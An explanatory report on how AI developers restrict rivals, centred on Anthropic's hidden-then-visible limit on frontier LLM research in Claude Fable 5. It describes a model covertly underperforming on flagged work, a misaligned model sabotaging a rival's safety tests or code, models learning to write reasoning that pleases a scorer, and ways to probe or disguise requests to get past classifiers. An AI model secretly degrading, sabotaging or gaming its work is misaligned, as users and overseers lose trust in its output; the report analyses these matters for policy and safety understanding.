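Anthropic's written terms give individuals less protection than companies. The liability limits in its consumer terms protect only Anthropic and its associates, and users agree to cover the losses that their breaches cause. A student with a Claude Pro subscription could in principle owe more for a breach than a company that spends millions on the API. Anthropic would be unlikely to pursue such a claim, and consumer law might prevent it.

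Suspending a customer is faster than suing for damages. Anthropic can suspend a business customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the ban on competing products, and it can end any commercial contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. It can do either without persuading a judge that a product "competes". OpenAI has similar powers to suspend customers who violate its agreement, but its May 2025 terms let it terminate the contract only if the customer commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within 30 days, goes out of business or becomes insolvent.

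### Cutting off access

Anthropic used this power twice in the summer of 2025. In June it cut off nearly all the Claude 3 model capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding tool. In August it revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, saying that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's uses included benchmarking and safety testing.

That example shows how far a ban on building competing products can reach. A company that benchmarks a rival's model learns where its own is weaker, which helps it compete even if it copies nothing. It also learns whether its safety measures are worse than its rival's, which most people would want it to know, but the terms do not distinguish between benchmarking to compete and benchmarking to compare safety.

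OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, another coding tool, is better documented. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor. It proposed an end date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep access to existing models but get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

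OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. Its custom contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and cancelling was the strongest response it could make without having to prove a violation. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, citing Musk's admission about xAI and an earlier breach of contract by Twitter after Musk bought it. Cursor therefore lost its access to OpenAI's models partly because of a violation by xAI, a different company.

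The immediate effect was limited. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic and that the two companies were talking. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that developers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services.

OpenAI may have had another reason to worry about the sale. A tool like Cursor passes requests and answers between developers and models. Depending on the tool's privacy rules, its owner might be able to collect a great deal of frontier-model output and evidence of which answers developers accepted, which would be valuable training data for a rival. Ending the contract reduces this risk only partly, because some of the same data could still pass through Cursor if developers use their own API keys.

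Anthropic made the opposite choice about the same customer. Engadget reports that co-founder Tom Brown said the company would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Anthropic's clause is broader than OpenAI's, and xAI's models compete with Claude too. Apparently a developer's commercial interests can matter as much as the wording of its terms when it decides whom to cut off.

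Cutting off access also works only against customers the developer can identify. Cursor and OpenAI had contracts in their own names, but a laboratory that hides its identity behind ordinary-looking accounts can open new ones when the developer closes the old ones.

### How distillation works

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. Suppose the teacher model has written "The run slowed down because of the" and gives "network" 60%, "data" 30% and "disk" 10%. A student model that is still learning gives the same three words 50%, 30% and 20%. Training reduces a loss that measures how badly the student's probabilities fit the teacher's:

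loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum is over all words. With natural logarithms, the loss in this example is 0.94. Its lowest possible value is 0.90, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's. Someone who runs the teacher can see all its probabilities and use them at every position in every text. These probabilities give much more information than the chosen word alone, such as the fact that "disk" was a plausible answer.

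An API customer usually sees only the chosen word. If that word is "network", the loss for that position is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If it is "disk", the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Averaged over many samples, these losses come to the same 0.94, so the customer is training the student towards the same target. But each sample is a noisy estimate of that target. Even after sampling this position 100 times, a customer's estimate of the teacher's 10% probability for "disk" would typically be off by about 3 percentage points.

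In practice customers rarely repeat a prompt so many times. They write many prompts in the areas where the student is weak and send them to the teacher. They throw away the bad answers, which is easy in mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. They continue training the student on the rest, test it, and write more prompts for whatever it still gets wrong. The student learns the habits that the good answers share, such as breaking a problem into steps or testing code before returning it.

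Anyone can do this with a student model that already works reasonably well. Henderson and Lemley cite Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers made from Meta's open Llama weights and answers from ChatGPT. Its output resembled ChatGPT's, although the model was much smaller.

### Who has accused whom

In 2023, news reports alleged that Google had trained on output from OpenAI's models and that a prominent researcher had resigned over it. Google denied training its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT data, and the researcher later returned to the company. OpenAI was also accused of training on content from YouTube, which Google owns.

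OpenAI has since accused Chinese startups, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of misusing Claude on an industrial scale for training.

Musk's testimony about xAI is much better evidence than the other claims, because he made the admission under oath and against his own interest. Those claims come from companies with commercial reasons to make them, and most of the proof would be in private logs that outsiders can't inspect. Similarities between two models prove little by themselves, because a developer that trains on web pages can pick up a rival's phrasing from the many model answers posted online, without querying the rival's model.

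A developer can look for distillation by watching for accounts that send huge numbers of similar prompts or seem to act together. Doing this well may require reading customers' prompts, some of which are confidential. Researchers have also tried hiding a pattern in a model's outputs that a model trained on them would inherit. If this works, the developer can find evidence of copying in the student model without identifying the accounts that collected the data.

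### How distillation differs from buying research work

Distillation changes the student's weights, leaving the buyer with a model it can run without paying the teacher's developer. A rival that buys research labour gets a better training recipe or a repaired job, and has to pay again for the next one.

Distillation is also easier for the developer to detect, because its prompts tend to follow patterns. The engineer's question may take up only a single conversation, which the developer can't detect by counting requests.

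One session can provide both research labour and material for distillation. Suppose a company has an agent such as ATTUNE spend several hours speeding up a training recipe and explaining its choices. The company gets a faster recipe, and if it then trains its own model on the transcript, it is also distilling the agent's skill. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms appear to forbid competitors from doing either, but the developer sees only the session, not what the customer does with the transcript afterwards.

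Henderson and Lemley advise developers to rely more on technical measures and less on doubtful contract terms. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5 by adding safeguards against requests for frontier LLM development. It explained in the system card that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that the safeguards would keep Claude from speeding up the companies most willing to break those terms.

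## How did Anthropic restrict AI research on Claude Fable 5, and why did it change the method?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a limit on frontier LLM development that customers could not see. Researchers objected within hours. By the end of the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible, but it kept the limit in place.

### The original announcement

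In its launch post, Anthropic named three areas where classifiers would check requests to Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it, and Anthropic would tell the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the post, including Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to another model.

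Anthropic left frontier LLM development off this list and described its restriction on that work only in section 1.5 of the system card, on page 13 of 319. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reproduces the original wording. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

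Anthropic disclosed the policy but planned to hide each use of it. It described the restriction in the card on release day and stated there that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Some press reports missed this. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly claims that the model's documentation did not disclose the restriction and that researchers found Fable 5 quietly passing requests to a lesser model. The launch post was more misleading than the card, because a customer who read only the post would have expected a notice whenever Anthropic intervened.

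### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic gave three examples of how it might limit the model: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It didn't say which it used. With all three, the same underlying model answers the request, but the developer intervenes before or while it does.

Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Chatbots routinely receive instructions that users don't see, and a developer can add one for a single request, such as an instruction to give only general advice. This takes little effort and is easy to reverse, but the model might mention the extra instruction in its answer.

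A steering vector changes the model's internal state instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A developer can collect the activations for two kinds of text, such as expert answers and basic ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers that points from one kind of answer towards the other. The developer then adds a multiple of it while the model is running:

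h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. If h were (2, 5), v were (1, −2) and α were 0.5, the new activations would be (2.5, 4). Real lists have thousands of entries. A small α may have no noticeable effect, while a large one can make the text incoherent.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the originals alone. In one common version, the developer adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to one large table:

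W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. A developer could train B and A to make the model worse at one subject and load them only when a classifier flags a request.

Anthropic expected the interventions to make Fable 5 less effective at developing frontier LLMs and to have minimal effect otherwise. It did not describe deliberately adding errors to anyone's work, but a weaker answer about training software may well contain more bugs, and a customer who found one could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it.

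### The objections

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who had recently led work at the research institute AI2, and who called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in such an underhand way. In Interconnects, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose its visible limits on cybersecurity and biology, but he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well, a design the company adopted a day later.

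Others objected to the restriction itself, and their complaints apply just as much to a visible limit. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy of "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, the company behind the training speedrun tests, took Anthropic to be telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

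Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, imagined Fable 5 becoming "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the project. Anthropic had aimed the limit at frontier LLM development, so most such projects should not have been affected. The limit could still affect a medical project if the classifier flagged it by mistake, or if it needed the same large-scale training software as a frontier developer.

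Safety researchers had a similar problem. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that when its author asked friends in the field whether their work would trigger the limit, almost none could tell. Some of their work, such as experiments on making models safer during pre-training, is very close to frontier development. This uncertainty made them very hesitant to use Fable 5, so the policy discouraged even people whose requests Anthropic would never have flagged.

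### The apology and the revised card

Anthropic told WIRED and Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would show users when the safeguards applied. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints the longer explanation that Anthropic posted for developers. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said that hidden safeguards could be targeted more narrowly, which allowed a quick launch with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

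The decision satisfied critics only in part. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison, a software developer and blogger, would have preferred that Anthropic drop the whole category of refusals. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic defended keeping the restriction by citing its terms of service and national security.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The revised section 1.5 describes a classifier and a fallback, and no longer contains the 0.03% estimate. The changelog doesn't mention the removal, but the estimate was probably no longer accurate, since Anthropic expected the visible version to make more mistakes. Anthropic had originally promised customers that the safeguards would not affect the vast majority of "coding work". In the revision, it promised the same for the vast majority of "AI development or research".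 This is a stronger promise, since AI research is far more likely than ordinary coding to be close to the restricted area.

### Why hide the limit?

The main argument for secrecy is that people trying to get round a safeguard often test many versions of a request, and a visible block shows them which versions failed. A slightly worse answer gives them much less information. The UK AI Security Institute has published an automated method that uses this sort of feedback against Anthropic's classifiers. If the block is visible, the developer also has to stop requests that are merely close to the restricted area. A spokesperson quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* described this as casting "a wider net" that catches more harmless requests.

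This argument works only if the people Anthropic worried about could not recognise a weakened answer. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* predicted that China would learn to spot the pattern within a few hours. Another doubted this, because someone who had never seen Fable 5's full-strength work on AI research would have nothing to compare the weaker work with. Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction before outsiders could find out who was right.

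The post's author also asks why Anthropic did not use hidden limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where failure would be worse. Anthropic told developers that it had been running classifiers for some time and could extend them for the Fable 5 launch, but that frontier LLM development was a new category, and a robust visible classifier for it would have taken longer. This suggests that Anthropic hid the limit to save time, not necessarily because it thought secrecy was the better long-term defence.

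One argument against secretly weakening a model's answers is that users can't report mistakes they don't notice. When a request is visibly blocked by mistake, users can complain, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits such complaints with improving Anthropic's earlier classifiers. With a secret restriction, the developer gets less evidence of its mistakes and could widen the restriction over time without outsiders noticing.

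A hidden limit also gives users reason to suspect ordinary bad answers. Suppose a researcher works on training software and the limit affects 4% of her questions. Fable 5 gives a poor answer 10% of the time when unrestricted and 60% of the time when limited. Out of 1,000 questions, the 960 unrestricted ones produce 96 poor answers and the 40 limited ones produce 24. The safeguard therefore causes one in five of her poor answers, and she can't tell which. For someone whose questions were limited at the overall rate of 0.03%, it would cause only about one in 550. Most customers had no reason to worry, but those working near the restricted area couldn't know which case applied to them.

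Hidden limits also interfere with testing. If Anthropic had kept the limits hidden, neither Prime Intellect nor its readers could have known whether Fable 5's speedrun result reflected the model's full ability. Customers would also have paid full price for weakened answers. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus.

### What Claude's own answers add

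Anthropic studies whether its models might have something like wellbeing, and section 7.6 of the system card covers two concerns about the hidden limit. The first is that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic measured distress from the model's text and from probes, small detectors that read its internal activations. The launched version showed no more distress than the unrestricted model.

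Whatever one thinks about distress in a language model, the reasoning failures were an engineering problem, because Anthropic wanted to weaken one skill and leave the rest alone. At least some early attempts also damaged other abilities. The launched version may well have avoided this, but outsiders had no way to check.

The second concern was that the limit might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and according to Anthropic the central ones had been resolved by launch, though section 7.6 doesn't identify them. Mythos 5 preferred the later fallback version but still had some concerns, which Anthropic doesn't expect to resolve fully.

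*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also reports Fable 5's opinion of the safeguards. The model described silent weakening as more uncomfortable than a refusal, but thought a narrow, publicly disclosed version defensible. It worried more about the precedent. Fable 5 had searched the web before answering, and the author thinks critical articles probably influenced it. Such interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, because training also shapes what it says about itself. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

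### What a blocked user sees now

In Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, an Opus model now answers the flagged request, and a notice explains the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches it back. Switching back can trigger another fallback because the flagged request is still in the conversation, but editing that request often helps. Users can turn off automatic switching, and the conversation then pauses when a classifier flags something.

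The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and Claude's stored memory. So a researcher could trigger a fallback by uploading a folder of papers that includes one on distributed training, even if her question was about something else.

Software that uses the API (the interface through which programs call the model) does not fall back to another model by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the program receives a normal response with a refusal marker and the category "frontier_llm". If the classifier blocks the request before Fable 5 has written anything, the answer is empty. A developer can program a retry on another model or ask Anthropic's servers to handle it. The servers then keep a record for about an hour that the conversation fell back, and may send later requests straight to the second model. If a company has not planned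 for refusals, its coding agent could stop halfway through a job.

The fallback model, Opus 4.8, could still help the engineer speed up her slow training run, since Amazon ran ATTUNE partly on it. But she would lose Fable 5's additional capability. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, Opus 4.8 closed less than half as much of the gap to the human record as Fable 5 did.

The classifiers have another drawback for customers with confidential code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic stores Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run the classifiers, and for up to two years if it flags a policy violation. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable 5 because of this data retention. A company whose training software is a trade secret might worry more about the stored copies than about an occasional fallback.

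### How many flags are mistakes?

Anthropic admitted that making the limit visible would also make it easier to work around, and that keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a while. A user called frb1 copied the company's full post in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

In one early example, a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was using Fable 5 to check and fix possible errors in the mathematics of a published machine-learning paper when it switched to Opus 4.8. Other classifiers misfired too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" moved the reporter to a weaker model, although the same question soon worked normally. In Anthropic's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered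 a safety refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not say how many of these refusals each classifier caused, and the cybersecurity classifier may account for most of them.

Nobody can work out from the 0.03% estimate how many flags were mistakes. Suppose that customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 really are attempts to build a competing frontier model. The classifier catches 95 of those. It also wrongly flags 0.02% of the other 999,900 requests, which is about 200. It has then flagged 295 requests, close to 0.03% of the total, and the share of flags that are correct is

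95 / (95 + 200) = 32%

So two-thirds of the flags are mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in 5,000, because harmless requests outnumber real targets by almost 10,000 to one. The table compares three invented examples, including this one.

| Requests out of 1,000,000 | Few real targets | More real targets, more precise classifier | Few real targets, wider net |
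|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Real targets caught | 95 | 285 | 98 |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 200 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total flagged | 295 | 295 | 1,098 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 32% | 97% | 9% |

The first two classifiers flag the same number of requests, but most of one's flags are wrong and almost all of the other's are right. The broader classifier catches three more real targets than the first but also flags 800 more harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this kind of tradeoff when it made the limit visible, though the real numbers may be much better or worse.

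Wrong flags also affect some users more than others. If, in the first example, 5,000 of the harmless requests came from academics and safety researchers who work on training software, and those requests received all 200 wrong flags, the classifier would block 4% of them and no other harmless ones. Anthropic expected the original limit to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but that could happen whether it was affecting the right companies or repeatedly affecting the same innocent ones.

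Anthropic charges for a request that its frontier LLM, biology or distillation classifiers block before the model has written anything, but not for one that its cybersecurity classifier blocks. It does this to discourage large-scale probing of the safeguards, and it reports that the three charged categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. But most flags can still be wrong when that rate is low, as the first example shows. At Fable 5's launch price, a blocked request that included 200,000 tokens of code would cost $2 before any caching discount. Retrying on Opus costs extra.

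Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the share of flagged requests found harmless on review, which its help pages do not give.

### What later models do

Anthropic kept the restriction on some of its later models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how the two most recent Opus models differ.

| Model | Treatment of frontier LLM development |
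|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Hidden limit at launch, then a visible fallback |
| Claude Mythos 5 (vetted partners only) | None of Fable 5's classifiers |
| Claude Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Same visible fallback as Fable 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Visible fallback to Opus 5 for a small set of tasks |

The examples of restricted work have also changed. The June card listed pre-training pipelines, but the current help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 omits them and adds writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. The only example for Opus 5.5 is kernels for certain accelerators. These lists are illustrations, so Anthropic may still restrict help with pre-training pipelines. Writing kernels for ordinary NVIDIA GPUs is presumably less likely to trigger a fallback than writing them for a rival's own chip.

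Anthropic says that it matches safeguards to what each model can do, but Opus 5 does not fit that policy neatly. On CoBench, the diagnosis test, the unrestricted Opus 5 slightly outscored Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as the restricted Fable 5.1, although the score may understate Mythos 5.1's ability. Fable 5 did much better than Opus 5 in the Prime Intellect speedrun, but a rival that mainly wants help finding out why a training run failed could use Opus 5, which is about as good at that kind of diagnosis, and avoid the restriction.

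It is less clear how Anthropic treats its newest and smaller models. *Refusals and fallback* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 among the models with classifiers, but Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and category, so the list does not show that either model blocks AI research. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to 9 November 2026. As of 24 November, *Refusals and fallback* did not name Fable 5.2 in its list of models with classifiers, although it also refers to Fable models in general.

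### Can researchers apply for access?

Security professionals with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and life sciences organisations can apply to a similar scheme. In the September system card, Anthropic says that vetted life sciences users can get Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards for their field, and that cybersecurity users would follow. Anthropic mentions no equivalent for AI researchers in the card or the help pages.

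AI researchers can report a mistake after the fact, through feedback in the apps or Anthropic's appeal form for API requests. These reports may eventually improve the classifier, but they don't give a university group advance permission to use Fable 5 on a project it knows will trigger the limit.

One possible reason is that vetting might not screen out rival AI companies. In biology or security, Anthropic can check who someone is and whether the work is defensive, but a rival could pass both checks and still be the customer the restriction is meant to stop. A scheme for universities and safety groups would be easier to design, since Anthropic could exclude anyone who sells a competing model. It would still have to decide how to handle groups that publish their methods, which a rival could read. Anthropic's commercial terms already allow it to approve competing work, but the help pages don't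 explain whether that approval also removes the classifier.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offers vetted partners that defend critical software a version without the limit, Mythos 5. Anthropic confirms in its developer documentation that Mythos 5 doesn't include Fable 5's classifiers. If one of those partners also trains AI models, only its contract and Anthropic's other monitoring would keep it from using Mythos 5 for that.

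Anthropic defended the restriction to Fortune as standard across the industry. This is a fair description of contract terms, but it may not be true of technical limits. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the change, but it was assessing all of the filters together. Neither statement shows whether OpenAI or Google has a technical limit on AI research, and customers would have trouble detecting a hidden limit like Anthropic's first version from the answers alone.

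## Does withholding AI research help from rivals make AI development safer?

In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic defended the limit on frontier LLM development as a safety measure, citing an argument it had made in February in section 6.1 of its *Risk Report* (2026).

### The argument

Section 6.1 covers the risk that Anthropic, even if it keeps the direct risks of its own models low, may speed up other developers, who could then build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". They could distil Claude, obtain leaked trade secrets, or study Claude to learn how to improve their own models. Anthropic might also speed up the whole industry by showing that AI makes money, which attracts investment, and by reserving computing power, which encourages suppliers to build more.

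This list doesn't include rivals asking Claude to do the research, which the Fable 5 limit is meant to stop. The omission probably reflects timing. In the first version of the system card, Anthropic cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" as the reason for the limit, so it seems to have started worrying about this kind of help once its models became good at it.

By August, the list included developers who use Claude to advance their own AI work in breach of Anthropic's terms, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a section-by-section commentary on the company's second report. Anthropic also gave distillation its own section, partly because a distilled model might inherit Claude's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

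In February, Anthropic wrote that it wasn't obvious whether faster AI development is good or bad overall, and called acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding that its direct risks were low. It still concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test, because a company at the frontier can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy. It reached the same conclusion in August. Mowshowitz replies that a company that believes it is hastening dangerous systems everywhere should think harder about whether to continue.

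The Fable 5 limit is a much smaller response to the same worry. It works only if Fable 5 would help rivals more than the alternatives, the classifier catches the developers that matter, and the resulting delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

### How long a delay?

Fable 5 probably gives real uplift in the restricted area. Anthropic's examples, such as distributed training infrastructure, are mostly engineering problems with a measurable result, and models did best on such problems in the outside tests. But how much the restriction delays rivals depends on how much better Fable 5 is than the alternatives.

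In Prime Intellect's speedrun, the unrestricted Opus 5 and the open-weight Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 but beat Opus 4.8, the original fallback model. On that evidence, a blocked rival would do better to switch models than to accept the fallback. OpenAI and Google can also use their own models, so the companies best able to build a dangerous system are among those that need Claude least.

Suppose a rival needs 12 months to develop its next model without AI help, and spends four of those months on work that Anthropic restricts. Suppose also that it could do that work twice as fast with Fable 5, or 1.6 times as fast with the best alternative. The other eight months of work would take just as long with either model.

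| Help with the restricted work | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Fable 5 for all of it | 8 + 4/2 = 10 months |
| The best alternative for all of it | 8 + 4/1.6 = 10.5 months |
| Fable 5 for half, the alternative for half | 8 + 2/2 + 2/1.6 = 10.25 months |

A perfect classifier delays this rival by two weeks, and one that misses half the work delays it by about a week. If the rival had no alternative to Fable 5, a perfect classifier would delay it by two months. These numbers are invented, and the delay would be longer if Fable 5 had a larger lead, but the alternatives remove most of the effect in any case like this one.

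A rival can get around a closed account by signing up under a false name, but this doesn't help against the classifier, which screens the requests themselves. A rival could still disguise the work, for example by asking why one process keeps waiting for another without mentioning that the program trains a language model. This is harder with an agent like ATTUNE, which has to read the training software's source code to be useful. The classifier is therefore likely to hinder a company that wants to hand over whole projects more than one that asks well-chosen questions.

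### Would a slower rival be a safer one?

In a footnote to section 6.1, Anthropic gives reasons faster progress could raise or lower the risks of AI. The footnote doesn't distinguish a slowdown by everyone from a slowdown by rivals alone, but most of its considerations have different implications in the two cases. The table's first column lists Anthropic's considerations, and the other columns show the likely effect of each kind of slowdown.

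| What the pace of development affects | Every developer slows | Only rivals slow |
|---|---|---|
| Time to study models that are capable but not yet dangerous | More | Little change, because the leader sets the pace |
| Time to improve safeguards | More for everyone | More for rivals, none for the leader |
| Time for governments and the public to adapt | More | No more before the first dangerous system, perhaps more before others follow |
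| Democracies' lead over authoritarian states | Shrinks if those states don't slow down | Grows if the limit hinders developers in those states |
| Chance that advanced AI comes from today's training methods, which Anthropic considers relatively safe | Falls | Falls for rivals only |
| Computing hardware available when advanced AI arrives, which could make progress more abrupt | More | More for rivals only |

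The first three rows list Anthropic's reasons for thinking that acceleration adds to risk. Limiting rivals does little about two of them. It does more to protect a democratic lead, if the developers it slows are in authoritarian states. The classifier can't ensure that, because it treats the same request the same way whether it comes from an American university or a Chinese laboratory.

Anthropic says it is worried about developers with weaker safeguards, but the limit applies equally to companies whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's or better. Anthropic could instead give access to any developer that met a published safety standard. Unlike a delay alone, that would give rivals a reason to improve their safeguards.

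The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than most of the developers it slows down. This is plausible but hard to establish from outside, and the August report contains some evidence against it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally exposed its models' written reasoning to the process that scores them in training. This affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Models trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the scorer, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. For almost a year, Anthropic also ran about 133 million exchanges from a contractor's workers without its biological weapons classifiers.

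Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for disclosing these failures when it didn't have to. He also thinks the failures make OpenAI's that summer look less exceptional. A company that discloses its mistakes may look worse than one that keeps quiet, so the disclosures don't show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals. But they weaken the case for assuming that it is much safer.

The most common objection is that Anthropic keeps using its models without the limit. In August it revealed an unreleased system, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company would keep Model 2 internal but was not slowing development broadly. On CoBench, which uses problems Anthropic's engineers have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%, so Anthropic's lead in research tools is larger than it appears from its public models.

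Anthropic would presumably answer that a lead gives a careful company time to take precautions. There is some evidence for this, since Anthropic first deployed Model 2 only in the parts of the company with better controls. But METR's autumn assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the company seems so far to be using its lead both to move faster and to take precautions. If it uses none of the extra lead for safety, slowing its rivals only changes who reaches a dangerous capability first.

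### The risk that Claude sabotages a rival's research

Anthropic has another reason, unrelated to speed, to keep Claude out of other laboratories. Its risk reports list eight ways in which a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could raise the odds of a later catastrophe. In "Pathway 7", Claude undermines research at another company with the resources to train frontier models.

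If a rival let Claude write most of its training code and run safety tests on its next model, a misaligned Claude could weaken a test so that a dangerous model passes, or leave a hidden flaw in the code for a later model to exploit. The rival's engineers might miss the sabotage, and Anthropic would be unlikely to see it. In February, Anthropic expected that other frontier developers would, in some cases, make substantial use of Opus 4.6.

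Anthropic gives three mitigating factors in the Fable 5 system card, and rates two of them moderate and one weak.

One moderate factor is that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, probably has no consistent goal of sabotaging anyone. Anthropic thinks it might occasionally try in unusual circumstances, but that these would rarely coincide with the most damaging opportunities. Anthropic made only "a few very lightweight assessments" of whether Claude would behave differently when working for another developer. In those tests, the models tended to view Anthropic and its leadership more positively than other developers, but not to the point of undermining those developers. The UK AI Security Institute also found that when testers started Mythos 5 partway through an attempt to compromise research, it continued the attempt more often than earlier models had. Anthropic doesn't consider this actively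 dangerous, because the model had not begun the sabotage itself.

The other moderate factor is limited use. Most of the risk comes from frontier developers, but Anthropic's terms bar them from using Claude for this work, and the new classifiers give them less reason to try. Monitoring is the weak factor because Anthropic can see far less of what Claude does at another company than at its own, although it thinks the customer would probably notice clumsy or inexplicable actions.

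This argument for the limit is in some ways better than the argument about speed, because it applies even if the rival is as careful as Anthropic and doesn't depend on whether slower progress is safer. The limit also has a benefit that Anthropic doesn't mention. If several developers build their next models with the same Claude model, one hidden flaw could spread to all of them, and the limit makes that less likely.

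However, a blocked request to Fable 5 falls back to an Opus model, so a rival that accepts the fallback is still relying on Claude. A rival that switches to another company's model takes on that model's risks, and outsiders don't know whether those are smaller. The limit would reduce the overall risk of sabotage only if rivals turned to a more trustworthy model or gave AI less responsibility.

The hidden version of the limit would also have made sabotage harder to spot. If Fable 5 had done strangely poor work on a rival's training code, the rival's engineers could not have known whether the safeguard or the model's own intentions had caused it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares the hidden version to a scheming AI, which appears to help its user while working against them, though here the company had told the model to underperform. Now that the limit is visible, an engineer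 who sees no notice can at least rule out this safeguard.

### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers often need the same help as those trying to make AI more powerful. Some study how to filter pre-training data so that a model never learns dangerous skills, which requires a pre-training pipeline. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. For a large model, they need software that runs it across many chips and records its internal activations. A classifier that detects distributed training infrastructure could easily flag this software by mistake.

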